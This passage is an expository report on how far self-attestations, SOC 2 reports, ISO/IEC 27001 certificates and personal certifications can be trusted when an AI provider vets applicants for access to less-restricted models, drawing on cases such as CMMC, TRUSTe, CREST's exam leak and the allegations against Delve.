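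The first phase of the Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification began on 10 November 2025 and relied on self-assessment. The second phase, due a year later, would have used outside assessments more widely. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, suspended the second phase on 13 July 2026, as its *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) announced. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, blamed "prohibitive compliance costs" and bureaucracy that fell especially hard on small businesses, according to Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*.

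Contractors still have to meet the security requirements. According to the Department of War's *About CMMC*, companies holding controlled unclassified information assess themselves every three years and affirm every year that they still comply. Their status lapses if they miss an affirmation. The government also carries out some assessments itself.

The Pentagon asked industry for ideas and received more than 1,100 responses, over half of them in favour of the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). The SBA Office of Advocacy noted that the Pentagon asked about ways of "optimizing self-attestation capabilities". Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that in late October the task force reviewing the programme outlined short- and medium-term steps.

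The pause was mostly about money and effort. Davies also wanted a programme that depended less on assessments at a single point in time. That is a fair criticism of certificates, but it applies equally to a self-assessment every three years. Neither reason is evidence that contractors had become better at assessing themselves.

Assessment capacity was also a problem. GAO had warned in March that the Pentagon had no documented plan for a shortage of private assessors. By August, about 2,000 contractors had obtained the relevant certificate since early 2025, according to The Cyber AB. That is about a twentieth of the 40,000 estimated earlier. An AI company that required outside assessment for access would face a similar choice between long queues and exceptions.

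### Privacy promises and software forms

Self-attestation has also been unreliable outside defence. Under the Safe Harbor scheme, American companies could receive Europeans' personal data if they certified to the US Department of Commerce that they followed a set of privacy principles. For *The US Safe Harbor: Fact or Fiction?* (2008), the Australian consultancy Galexia checked the public list of members. Many entries were out of date, and only a minority of the listed companies met even the basic requirements for handling complaints. Some companies falsely claimed on their websites to be members.

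Galexia did this largely by reading the list and the companies' own privacy policies, so it checked whether companies had the promised arrangements on paper, not how they treated people's data. Anyone patient enough could have made the same check, including the department that kept the list.

Apple's privacy labels are a more technical example. App developers fill in the labels themselves to tell users what data an app collects. *Lalaine* (Xiao et al., 2023) compared the labels of several thousand iPhone apps with the data the apps actually collected and sent, and found that mismatches were common. Some arose because developers used other companies' code without fully understanding what it collected.

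An applicant for permissive access could easily make this kind of error. A company may know much less about its contractors' laptops than about its own. MORSECORP, for instance, used an outside company to host its email for more than four years without making sure that the host met the required security standard.

The US government has also tried self-attestation for the software it buys. From 2024, suppliers used a common form to attest that they followed secure development practices, such as protecting the systems they build software on. A chief executive, or someone authorised to commit the company, had to sign it. In January 2026 the White House's Office of Management and Budget withdrew the requirement, calling the process unproven and burdensome and arguing that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Agencies can still use the form.

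Unlike the complaint about defence contractors, this objection was that the paperwork did little for security, not that suppliers had been caught lying. Some of the wording also made a lie hard to identify. One item was whether the supplier had made a "good-faith effort" to keep its sources of code trustworthy. Almost any supplier could say yes, and an investigator would struggle to prove that answer false.

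### Whether signing makes people more honest

A signature might still be useful if signing made people more careful or honest. For some years, simply moving the signature to the top of a form seemed to achieve this. In *Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient*, Shu, Mazar and colleagues (2012) reported that people cheated less if they signed before filling in the form than if they signed at the bottom afterwards. One of their experiments used mileage reports from a car insurer's customers.

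The original researchers and two others later repeated the work, including a much larger version of one of the original laboratory experiments, and found no benefit from signing first (*Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, 2020). In 2021, the research blog Data Colada showed that the insurance data were fabricated, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper.

A provider can therefore put the signature wherever it likes. But the failed replication only compared two positions for a signature, so it doesn't show that a promise of honesty has no effect. Zickfeld and colleagues tested the effect of such promises more directly in *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*. They recruited a very large number of people in Britain and the United States to play an online game in which players earned money, then reported their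 income for tax, and could keep more by reporting less. The researchers randomly assigned players to see either no oath or one of about twenty oaths before they reported.

About half of the oaths measurably reduced evasion, and the most effective one cut it nearly in half. The rest made no clear difference. Neither experts nor the public predicted well which oaths would work best, so a provider's lawyers probably can't tell from reading a draft whether its wording will have any effect.

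Even the most effective oath prevented less than half of the evasion. The participants were ordinary people tempted by small sums, with no plan to cheat before the game began. An oath might persuade a busy security manager to check the login settings before ticking a box, but it is much less likely to stop somebody who has created a false company to get the model.

### What a named officer adds

Another way to strengthen a statement is to have a senior person sign it, as Anthropic requires for work on behalf of clients. Company accounts offer a precedent. In 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, American regulators ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of several hundred large companies to swear to their accounts. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act then made certification a regular duty for listed companies.

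In *Is CEO certification of earnings numbers value-relevant?* (2007), Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem found little sign that share prices responded to whether executives had certified. Beverly Hirtle of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, however, found that shares rose at banks whose chief executives certified, possibly because outsiders find a bank's accounts harder to judge. Neither result settles whether the accounts became more accurate. Share price changes reflect what investors learned from the signature, and investors may already have known which companies to trust.

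The case for an officer's signature rests more on its effects inside the company. An executive personally answerable for the statement has a reason to ask the IT department how it knows that everybody uses a security key. The executive can also order fixes, which a junior employee filling in a form often can't. If the statement proves false, the company will find it harder to claim that a clerk made it without authority.

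But the officer usually knows less about the controls than the staff do. If those staff are reluctant to report their own failures, as The Cyber AB described, the officer will repeat their optimistic answers under a more senior title. It makes sense to ask for the names of both the person who checked each control and the officer who accepts responsibility for the answer.

### Writing statements that somebody can check

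Most of these problems are easier to deal with if the statement is specific. The table gives specific versions of four general statements an applicant might make. The names and details are invented.

| General statement | Checkable statement |
|---|---|
| We use phishing-resistant authentication. | On 1 December 2026, all 14 people on the attached list needed a physical security key to log in. Jane Smith, head of IT, checked this in the login system and attached an export of its settings. |
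| Our staff have passed background checks. | Between March and October 2026, the screening company named below searched criminal records for all 14 people in the countries listed. It can confirm the dates. |
| We restrict outbound network traffic. | The testing machines can reach only the addresses on the attached list. On 1 December 2026, Raj Patel tried to connect to an address outside the list, and the firewall blocked him. |
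| All our tests are authorised. | Before each test, somebody with authority over the system signs a document naming the target and the dates. We keep these documents for three years and will produce any of them within two working days. |

The statements on the right are valuable partly because they take longer to write. Jane Smith has to open the login system to fill in hers, and she may discover there that two contractors still use text-message codes. This helps a careless but honest company find its own mistakes before the provider does. A dishonest company can still invent details, but it then has to forge an export or persuade a screening company to lie, and the provider may be able to expose this with a single phone call.

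A company's controls change, so a statement that was true in January can be false by June if the company has hired six people since. The provider should say when the statement expires and require the applicant to correct it within a fixed time, perhaps seven days, of learning that it is wrong. MORSECORP left its score of 104 in the database for about eleven months after its consultant reported a score of −142. A deadline for corrections would at least have made that delay a clear violation with a specific date.

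The form should also let applicants say that they don't yet fully meet a requirement. If the only alternative to "yes" is rejection, many will answer "yes" whether or not it is true. An applicant could instead write that 12 of its 14 users have security keys and that the other two will have them by 15 January, and the provider could admit the 12 and wait for the rest. The form should also cover outside suppliers. CMMC requires subcontractors to submit their own affirmations, according to the Federal Register, and an AI provider could at least ask which contractors will use the model and whose devices they will use.

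A provider has little reason to ask applicants to attest to facts it can see for itself, such as the age of a direct customer's API keys. The applicant's time is better spent attesting to facts that only the applicant can see, such as who approved a test.

A reviewer can't check a statement about the future on the day it is signed, however carefully it is worded. A promise such as "We will use the model only for lawful, authorised work" belongs in the contract, where it gives the provider grounds to act if the customer breaks it. But a reviewer should give it almost no weight in deciding whom to admit, because a criminal would sign it just as readily.

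## Reading a security certificate or audit report

An outside audit of a company's security claims gives a reviewer more evidence than the company's signed statement alone. But the auditor may have examined only one product, or only the written procedures, and the document's title rarely makes this clear, so the reviewer has to read further to find out what the auditor checked.

### A SOC 2 report from front to back

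Companies usually share SOC 2 reports only with customers and partners, but METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has put one on its website. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* is a Type I report on the platform that runs these tests. Anthropic asks for a Type II report in its list for Red Team Access, so METR's would not meet that item, but it has most of the parts a reviewer will come across.

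The auditor's opinion comes first. Insight Assurance, an accounting firm in Florida, concluded that METR had described its platform fairly as of 1 August 2025. It also concluded that the controls were suitably designed on that date to meet METR's security commitments, provided that they operated effectively and that Amazon Web Services (AWS), which hosts the platform, handled its share of the security. The auditor did not test whether the controls operated effectively, so the opinion would still be correct if METR had a good procedure for closing former employees' accounts but forgot to use it.

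CPA Exams Mastery's *Reporting and Opinions in SOC Engagements* lists four kinds of opinion that auditors can give: unqualified, qualified, adverse and disclaimer. An unqualified opinion, like METR's, has no reservations. A qualified opinion is favourable except on a stated point, and an adverse one is unfavourable. A disclaimer means the auditor could not get enough evidence to decide. A company that received any of the four can truthfully say it has a SOC 2 report. The audit firm Weaver explains in a brochure that a SOC audit has no pass or fail and is not a certification, so strictly speaking no company is "SOC 2 certified".

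The next part is management's assertion, a page in which METR confirms the same two points "to the best of our knowledge and belief". This is a self-attestation, worth more than an ordinary one only because an auditor examined it. METR also wrote the description of the system, selected the criteria and listed its own controls. A company therefore has a lot of influence over what its auditor examines.

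The system description defines what the audit covers. METR's covers the live platform, including its databases and a service that passes requests to AI models. It leaves out non-production accounts and developers' sandboxes, which are separate areas for trying out code. If METR's staff used a loosened model in a sandbox, the report would not help a reviewer judge how well they protected it. A reviewer should check whether the audit covers the computers on which the applicant plans to use the model. A security firm might have an excellent report that covers its customer portal but not its penetration testers' laptops, which are on a different network.

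The description also contains details that matter for custody. For example, METR's procedure allows three days to remove a departing employee's access, which an AI provider might find too long for a model that writes exploits.

The criteria come from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. METR's report covers only security. It lists the controls METR uses to meet each criterion, and a reviewer needs to read their exact wording. The control on logins requires "a unique username, password, MFA, and/or SSH keys" (MFA is multi-factor authentication, and SSH keys are files that identify a user to a server). The "and/or" leaves it unclear which combination is compulsory, and the control doesn't specify phishing-resistant authentication, which Anthropic requires for Red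 Team Access. Another control is that METR performs background checks on new employees, but it doesn't specify what the checks cover or whether they extend to people hired before the policy began.

The controls should also fit the organisation. One of METR's controls is to notify customers of critical system changes through its website, although, according to the description, METR runs the platform only for its own use. This may just be standard wording, but a reviewer could reasonably ask about it. In May 2026 the AICPA told those who inspect audit firms to watch for identical risk assessments and tests across clients, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026).

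In a Type II report, the auditor also describes how it tested each control and what it found. METR's Type I report has no such results. KPMG's *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) advises readers to check whether the auditor inspected evidence, watched the control operate or repeated the procedure, and to be wary if the auditor mostly just asked staff. It also warns against tests of a single example. Inspecting one security alert proves that the company has an alarm system, but not that anybody dealt with the alerts during the rest of the year. KPMG sells SOC 2 audits and has an interest in making quick, cheap ones look inadequate, but a reviewer can easily apply this advice to any report.

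If a control fails a test, the auditor records an exception. The accounting firm CBIZ reviewed 193 SOC reports and found at least one exception in 54.9% of them (*The Evolution of SOC Reporting*, 2025). The sample included SOC 1 reports, which cover controls relevant to clients' financial accounts, so the rate for SOC 2 alone may differ. Failures to review who had access caused 15.6% of the exceptions, and failures in handling departing staff caused another 12%. Both are much more relevant to an access gate than an exception about the approval of a business document, because they can leave a model with loosened safeguards open to people who should no longer have it.

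Only 10.9% of the reports had a qualified opinion. CBIZ found reports with eight to ten exceptions, mostly in the same area, whose auditors still gave an unqualified opinion. Auditors don't have to explain such a decision. A reviewer who reads only the opinion will miss these failures. A report with no exceptions isn't necessarily better than one with two, since a weak test finds fewer failures.

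A reviewer should then check the dates. A Type II report covers a period, often between three months and a year, while METR's covers only 1 August 2025. Insight Assurance signed it four and a half months later, on 16 December. CBIZ suggests asking about any report that took more than 90 days, because either the auditor was slow or the company took too long to provide evidence. Between those two dates, METR changed the main software it used for its evaluations. It disclosed the change in the report and said it had had no significant incidents since 1 August, but the auditor's opinion applies only to that day, which was sixteen months in the past by December 2026.

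Finally, a report may carve out work that the company leaves to its suppliers. METR relies on AWS to guard the data centres and destroy old hardware, and Insight Assurance did not examine either. METR reviews AWS's own SOC 2 report every year, and a reviewer worried about these risks would need to do the same. The company may also leave some controls to its customers. SOC 2 reports in CBIZ's sample listed 8.9 such controls on average, and CBIZ is suspicious of reports that list none. METR's lists none, probably because METR is the only user of the platform.

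### What an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers

An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate is much shorter, often a page or two. The auditor certifies a management system, meaning the way a company identifies its security risks, chooses controls and checks whether they work. Two certified companies can therefore have quite different controls.

*Exploring the Adoption of the International Information Security Management System Standard* (Özmen, Heikkilä and Ojanen, 2026) describes how a company gets certified. An outside auditor first reads the company's documents and then checks whether its practices meet the standard. The certificate usually lasts three years, with regular surveillance audits in between. According to earlier research cited in the paper, getting certified takes 6 to 18 months and costs more than €50,000. This would put off many impostors, but it would also be a heavy burden for an honest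 testing firm with three employees.

The scope statement on the certificate specifies which part of the organisation the auditor assessed, which can be anything from one local office to an entire corporation. Suppose a company's certificate covers "hosting services provided from the Leeds office" and the red team that will use the model works in Manchester. The certificate is genuine, but it is not evidence about that team.

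The statement of applicability is a separate document, and a reviewer usually has to ask for it. The standard has an annex of 93 controls, according to IA-UK's *ISO 27001*. In the statement, the company records which of these it applies and why it leaves out the rest. A company that develops no software can reasonably omit secure coding, but it would be more concerning if it left out staff screening or managing access rights. The certificate normally cites a version of the statement, and the applicant should send that version.

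Even with both documents, a reviewer learns less about failures than from a SOC 2 Type II report, because the ISO auditor's detailed findings normally go to the company and its customers see only the certificate.

The reviewer also has to check who issued the certificate. National accreditation bodies assess the companies that issue certificates. Finland's, FINAS, had accredited six issuers for ISO/IEC 27001 as of May 2025, according to Özmen and colleagues. An unaccredited company can print an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate too, and it may look just as official. The reviewer can look up the issuer in the accreditation body's register, and then the certificate in the issuer's own register. The second search may also show that the issuer has suspended or withdrawn a certificate before its printed expiry date.

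A certificate for "ISO/IEC 27001:2013" is out of date whatever expiry date it has, because companies certified to that edition had to move to the 2022 edition by 31 October 2025.

### Mistakes that are easy to make

A small company that runs all its software on AWS may send a reviewer AWS's audit report in place of its own. Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, doesn't accept reports from cloud companies such as AWS, Google or Salesforce as a substitute, and it automatically gives an unsatisfactory rating to a supplier without a current report of its own (*Minimum Requirements for Third Parties During Assessment*).

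METR's report shows why this is sensible. METR left only two jobs entirely to AWS, guarding the buildings and destroying the hardware. METR itself decided who got an account, how they logged in and when they lost access. An AI provider that accepted AWS's report from such an applicant would learn a lot about the data centre's physical security but nothing about how the applicant managed accounts and access.

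The table lists some other mistakes.

| What the reviewer sees | Easy mistake | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A "SOC 2 compliant" badge on a website | The auditor was satisfied | The opinion and exceptions in the report itself |
| A report or certificate in a parent company's name | It covers the subsidiary that applied | The legal names and the boundaries of the system |
| A detailed account of the company's security | The auditor wrote it | Whether it comes from the system description, which the company writes |
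| A control called "access management" | It matches the AI provider's requirement | The wording of the control, and the test if there is one |
| A signature from last month | The evidence is recent | The date or period that the auditor examined |

A reviewer can also read too much into a missing report. Schoenfeld's *Cyber Risk and Voluntary Service Organization Control (SOC) Audits* found that about 29% of S&P 500 companies had SOC audits, and that companies were more likely to have one if they managed data for corporate customers. A car manufacturer with a first-rate red team might have no SOC 2 report simply because no customer has asked for one.

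In addition to the report, Penn Medicine asks suppliers for the results of recent penetration tests and for technical evidence of particular controls, such as encryption. An AI provider could do the same on a smaller scale by choosing the two or three controls that matter most and asking for evidence of each.

### Whether certified organisations are more secure

If careful companies are more likely to have a certificate, it can help a reviewer deciding who gets access, even if getting it does nothing for a company's security. But once a provider makes the certificate compulsory, careless companies will get it too. The requirement still does some good if they have to fix their security to get it. Otherwise, the certificate will become less useful as more careless companies get it, because it will no longer help the reviewer tell them from careful ones.

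The most direct evidence on what companies must fix to be certified comes from online shops, which must regularly pass a remote scan for security flaws if they take card payments. For *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020) built a shop with 35 planted flaws, 29 of which a remote scan could in principle detect. They ordered scans from six companies, four of them on the card industry's approved list. After each scan, they fixed only what the scanning company required and ordered another, until the shop passed.

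All six companies certified the shop while it still had serious flaws. It passed the strictest scan with seven detectable flaws remaining and the most lenient with 25. The most lenient scan came from a company that was not on the approved list. Every scanner detected that the shop's database was open to the internet, but only two companies required a fix. None detected that the shop let customers send their login details unencrypted. Price was a poor indicator of quality, since one company charged $2,995 a year and another $495 for scans that used the same system and gave the same results.

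Because the researchers built the shop themselves, the results can't be explained by differences between firms that seek certificates and firms that don't. The experiment shows the least a merchant must fix to be certified, which was most of the flaws with the strictest scanner and very few with the most lenient. Real merchants may fix more than they have to. The experiment tested automated scans, so it doesn't measure how thorough SOC 2 and ISO audits are, since those auditors interview staff and read records.

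Rahaman and colleagues then ran 17 harmless checks on 1,203 real websites that took card payments, and found that 86% had at least one flaw serious enough to disqualify them from certification. The most common flaw, found on 63% of sites, was not checking whether scripts loaded from elsewhere had been tampered with. This part of the study is weaker evidence about certification, because the researchers assumed that most of the sites had passed a scan, since banks require it, and had no uncertified group for comparison.

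An earlier study, *Clubbing Seals* (Van Goethem, Piessens and colleagues, 2014), did include a comparison group. It examined seals, the small badges that some security companies let a website display if they scan it and find no problems. The study matched 2,238 websites that had seals with 2,238 that didn't, of the same type and almost the same popularity. It checked both groups for nine signs of good or bad security practice, such as settings that protect login cookies from theft. Only three differed by more than chance would easily explain, and two of those favoured the sites without seals.

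The matching accounts for popularity and type of business, but the researchers could not see the firms' budgets or whether anyone had hacked their sites before. One firm might buy a seal because it takes security seriously, and another because it has just been hacked. These motives would bias the comparison in opposite directions, so the study can't isolate the effect of the seal. It does suggest that a seal was a poor way to identify careful firms, which is what matters to a reviewer.

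Van Goethem and colleagues also built a test shop with 12 flaws and bought seals or took free trials from eight companies. No company found half of the flaws it was supposed to look for, and two found none. Like the card payment experiment, this tests the certifiers themselves, because the results don't depend on which firms seek certification.

The researchers then asked 1,000 sites with seals for permission to attack them by hand, and nine agreed. They spent at most one working day on each site and found severe flaws in seven. They found a flaw in one certified shop before testing began, when the apostrophe in "don't" in their message caused a database error. The nine volunteers may not be typical, and the researchers didn't attack any sites without seals, so the test can't show whether certified sites were better or worse.

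The figures most favourable to certificates come from insurance. Cyber Essentials is a British government-backed certificate for basic protections against common attacks. According to *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a 2024 speech by the UK cybersecurity minister Feryal Clark, certified organisations were 92% less likely than uncertified ones to make an insurance claim, which means uncertified organisations were about 12 times as likely to claim. If claims are rare and most insured organisations have no certificate, then certificates are also about 12 times as common among organisations that won't claim as among those that will. That likelihood ratio is three times the ratio of 4 in the earlier invented example about custody.

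The true value for an access gate is probably lower. Just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations, fewer than 1%, had the certificate in early 2024, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*. Such a small group could easily be unusual in other ways. For example, its members may have had better IT staff and newer computers before they applied. The speech gave no details of how the insurance data accounted for such differences.

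An earlier figure of 80% fewer claims came from comparing organisations with the same insurance policy, according to CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024). This removes differences in cover, but not differences between the kinds of organisation that buy the policy. CyberSmart also says many certifiers include insurance with the certificate, often for free. An organisation that never chose its policy might forget to claim on it.

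Neither figure separates the effect of the certificate from the effect of the kind of organisation that gets one. But for selection to explain the whole 92%, the organisations that chose to certify would have to have been about twelve times less likely to claim even without the certificate. That difference is large, so the protections themselves quite possibly prevented some attacks.

Clark also reported that organisations that required their suppliers to get Cyber Essentials had fewer incidents involving suppliers. This is closer to the situation of an AI provider, which would also be requiring others to hold a certificate. But organisations that set such a requirement probably vet their suppliers carefully in other ways.

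Recent research has done little to fill the gap for ISO/IEC 27001. Özmen and colleagues examined the websites of 97 Finnish technology firms, 35 of them certified, to learn how firms advertise their certificates. The earlier work they reviewed was mostly about why firms seek certification and how investors react. Two small studies found that certification did not benefit share prices, while a larger one, of 111 announcements, found that prices rose. Investors may expect a certified firm to win more customers, so a rise in its share price is not evidence of fewer break-ins.

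A student thesis by Pandey compares certified and uncertified organisations across 40 major data breaches. Like the fraud survey discussed earlier, it covers only cases where something went wrong, so it can't show whether certified organisations are breached less often. A better study would follow similar firms, starting before some of them got certified, and count the breaches in each group. It would be better still if a new law had required some of the firms to get certified, because those firms wouldn't have chosen it themselves.

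### Personal certifications and the CREST affair

The OSCP, the GPEN and CREST's exams for individual testers measure skill, which an attacker may also have. A provider that uses them to check a company's testing team should confirm that the certified people still work there, because they keep their certifications when they change jobs.

An exam pass is reliable evidence of skill only if candidates can't get the questions in advance. In August 2020 The Register, a technology news site, reported that training material from NCC Group, a large British security company, had leaked online along with cheat sheets to help candidates pass CREST's exams first time. CREST's chairman stepped aside temporarily and CREST appointed a former police officer to investigate, according to Vumetric's *CREST exam cheat-sheet scandal* (2020), a repost of The Register's coverage. Some of The Register's sources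 had little confidence in the investigation because of NCC Group's close links to CREST.

Someone had uploaded hundreds of files to Dropbox and GitHub, but CREST considered only 25 of them problematic, according to PortSwigger's *Security consulting firm insists no student gained an unfair advantage* (2021). CREST held NCC Group "vicariously responsible" for the employees involved. NCC Group (2021) accepted CREST's requirements. It said the breaches happened around 2012 to 2014 and attributed them to a small number of staff. It also stressed that the investigation had found no evidence that any of its candidates had gained an unfair advantage.

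Outsiders can't easily check that finding. CREST refused to publish the investigator's full report because it contained information given in confidence, and the refusal angered many in the industry, according to Vumetric's *We'd love to report on the outcome of the CREST exam cheatsheet* (2021). Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Concludes Investigation and Responds to NCC Group Exam Leak Scandal* (2021) reported that some people were also unhappy that those responsible went largely unpunished.

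This incident doesn't justify rejecting CREST certifications today. The leaked files covered two higher-level exams, for infrastructure and web application testers, while Anthropic's list names a different certification, the CREST Registered Tester. But a cheat sheet is easy to copy, and an exam body may take years to discover that candidates have one. A reviewer who doubts a tester's skill can ask for a redacted report of the tester's past work or a public credit for finding a flaw, both of which are harder to obtain by memorising answers.

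## Spotting certificates that have become too easy to get

An exam body can replace a leaked exam, as in the CREST affair, but a certificate that has gradually lost its value across a whole market is harder to repair. In certification inflation, a certificate comes to mean less as it becomes easier to get without meeting the standard. This can happen without anyone planning it, simply because companies choose who certifies them.

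### How choice among certifiers weakens a certificate

Suppose several auditors offer the same security certificate. Companies want it because their customers ask for it, and most would like to get it quickly and cheaply. An auditor who asks for less evidence saves its clients a lot of work, so companies that expect to struggle go there first. Stricter auditors lose those clients, and then some careful ones too, since a careful company also likes a cheap audit. Some of the strict auditors relax to keep their business, and others give up. Meanwhile the certificate keeps its name and cites the same standard, so the people who rely on it have no reason to notice. (The pressure would be weaker if somebody other than the client chose and paid the auditor.)

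Certificates can become easier to get even if no auditor lowers its standards, because a company that fails one audit can try another. In an invented example, each auditor passes 90% of careful companies and 20% of careless ones, and companies keep trying until they pass or run out of attempts.

| Attempts allowed | Careful companies that end up certified | Careless companies that end up certified | Likelihood ratio |
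|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 20% | 4.5 |
| 2 | 99% | 36% | 2.75 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 49% | 2.0 |
| 5 | nearly 100% | 67% | 1.5 |

After five attempts, the certificate is worth a third of what it was, even though every auditor is as strict as before. The calculation assumes that each audit's result is independent of the others. A badly run company would often fail for the same reasons each time, which slows the decline, but it can also look for an auditor who will pass it, which speeds the decline up.

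The reviewer sees only the audit that the applicant passed, so it is worth asking whether any other auditor has examined the applicant in the past two years and what that auditor concluded. An applicant could lie, but the other auditor would know that the answer was false.

### What happened at New York's garages

The best measurement of this process comes from car inspections. New York State requires emissions tests and licenses private garages to carry them out. The state also fixes the price, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't compete on price but can still attract customers by passing their cars. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests from 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and most garages also did repairs,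 which brought in far more money than the test.

About 93% of cars passed. Each additional station within 0.2 miles raised a station's pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points. Since only 7% of cars failed, that means about one in every 100 cars that should have failed got through. The first nearby competitor had roughly three times that effect.

Because stations with many competitors nearby might see better cars, the researchers controlled for make, model, age, mileage and neighbourhood. They also looked at cases where competition shouldn't matter. Stations that tested only their owner's fleet, such as a city's police cars, did not become more lenient when there were more stations nearby. Nor did competition raise pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch stations. The effect was concentrated in cars built before 2001, because the rules made it easier for mechanics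 to pass these cars by clearing the fault codes stored in their computers. New stations, which most needed customers, responded much more strongly to competition than established ones. Nobody observed the mechanics cheating, but it is hard to think of an innocent explanation that fits all these results.

Competition was probably not the main cause of cheating, though. Bennett and colleagues cite earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York that estimated inspectors fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed. Those studies concerned an older tailpipe test that was easier to manipulate, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but an extra one in 100 is still small beside them. Auditors could also be lenient in a market with only one or two of them.

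Raising the official standard may not help much either. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately after the change. If an AI provider starts demanding a harder certificate, applicants could likewise produce the new document and change little else. A better approach, as with New York's newer cars, may be to use tests that leave the inspector less room to fudge the result. For an access gate, such a test could be an export of the login settings.

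### Credit ratings before 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued bonds paid the agencies that rated them, much as companies pay for their own security audits. *The Credit Ratings Game* (2012), by Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, models this arrangement. In the model, an agency privately learns whether an investment is good and offers the issuer a rating, which the issuer buys only if it is favourable. An agency that inflates the rating earns a fee now but risks its reputation if the investment fails. With two agencies the issuer can shop around, and investors who take ratings at face value never learn about the rating it turned down. Investors can therefore be worse off with two agencies than with one. Agencies are most likely to inflate ratings in a boom, when few investments fail and investors are more trusting.

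In 2011, Becker and Milbourn tested how competition affected real ratings, using the growth of Fitch as a third major agency beside Moody's and Standard & Poor's. According to Bennett and colleagues' summary, ratings rose as competition increased and gave investors less accurate information. Becker and Milbourn studied corporate bond ratings, so their result doesn't by itself explain the failure of mortgage investments in 2008.

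Security auditors probably have less to fear from a mistaken assessment than rating agencies do. Bond defaults are public, but a company with poor security may go years without a known break-in. If one happens, outsiders may not learn which control failed or whether the auditor tested it.

### TRUSTe's privacy seals

A lax certificate also encourages adverse selection, because dubious businesses can safely apply if nobody will look closely. TRUSTe sold privacy seals for websites to display to reassure visitors. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman checked more than 500,000 leading websites against SiteAdvisor, a service that rated websites' safety. Of the sites with TRUSTe's seal, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the rest. The seal's likelihood ratio for trustworthiness was therefore roughly 0.45, so a visitor should have counted it against the site.

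Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. In his *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, the difference remained when he looked only at complex commercial sites. He also found that BBBOnline, a rival scheme with somewhat stricter requirements, did better, which suggests that the problem was weak checking rather than seals in general.

TRUSTe (2006) replied that its process was rigorous, saying that on average 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. Both claims could be true without contradicting Edelman. If dubious sites were especially keen to apply, many might still have been certified even though 12% of applicants were not. A site could also satisfy TRUSTe by rewriting its privacy policy, which wouldn't make the site safe to visit. A better objection to Edelman is that TRUSTe certified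 how sites handled personal information, which isn't quite what SiteAdvisor rated.

In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 annual rechecks of certified sites between 2006 and 2013, despite telling the public that it rechecked them every year. TRUSTe settled the case and agreed to pay $200,000. The case shows that a certificate can also become too easy to keep, though it doesn't confirm Edelman's figures. A reviewer who receives a two-year-old ISO/IEC 27001 certificate can ask for the date and result of the latest surveillance audit.

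### The allegations against Delve

Delve is an American start-up that sells software to help companies prepare for SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 audits and connects them with auditors. It promised to get companies through the process in days rather than months. Investors valued it at $300 million, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. In March 2026 an anonymous customer writing as DeepDelver published *Delve* (2026). Its central claim was that the company wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and that the audit firms signed them without real checks. DeepDelver also accused the company of giving customers ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never happened, and admitted that their own company had used such minutes.

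Much of the evidence came from a spreadsheet that Delve had accidentally left open to the public. It linked to hundreds of draft audit reports, including 494 SOC 2 reports. DeepDelver found the same sentence about software for protecting devices in 493 of them. All 259 Type II reports had the same tests with the same results. In every one, the auditor had been unable to test four controls, supposedly because the client had had no security incidents, no significant changes in key staff, no cyber incidents and no departing customers. Some drafts contained the auditor's conclusions before the client had described its business. One had an audit firm's name on the cover and a different firm's licence number at the end of the opinion.

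Delve attributed the similarities to standard industry templates, Inc. reported. That is a reasonable explanation for some of them, since auditors reuse wording and a clumsy phrase in a template will turn up in every report. But templates don't explain how 259 companies could all have gone through audit periods of typically three months without any of them losing a customer. Nor do they explain the result for one of the four controls, which required the company to have cyber insurance. The auditor recorded that this control could not be tested because there had been no incidents, although looking at the insurance policy would have been enough to test it.

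The case against Delve still has gaps. The files were drafts. DeepDelver showed that one company's final report matched its draft apart from the audit firm's signature, and wrote that the others matched too, but DeepDelver is an anonymous and plainly angry former customer. The files also don't show who knew what. They are good evidence that somebody filled in test results in bulk, which is all a reviewer needs to know to decide how much weight to give one of these reports.

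After the leak, Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, told clients that the accusations were false and their reports were valid. By early April 2026, the company was dropping audit firms that had fallen below its standards and offering customers free repeat audits and penetration tests, according to UDLAP's *Delve team*, a summary of TechCrunch's reporting. Delve maintained that its templates were only starting points, but Kaushik admitted that the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards. Y Combinator, a start-up investor that had backed Delve, parted ways with it, and The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reported that Delve had disappeared from Y Combinator's directory. Several well-known clients announced that they were moving to competitors.

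The AICPA responded in May 2026 with guidance that doesn't name Delve. It told inspectors of audit firms that looking at one SOC 2 file is often not enough. If a firm's timetables seem unreasonable, inspectors should compare several SOC 2 engagements, often about five, from different partners, according to the Journal of Accountancy. An AICPA official said that some firms were relying too much on outside software platforms and too little on their own judgement.

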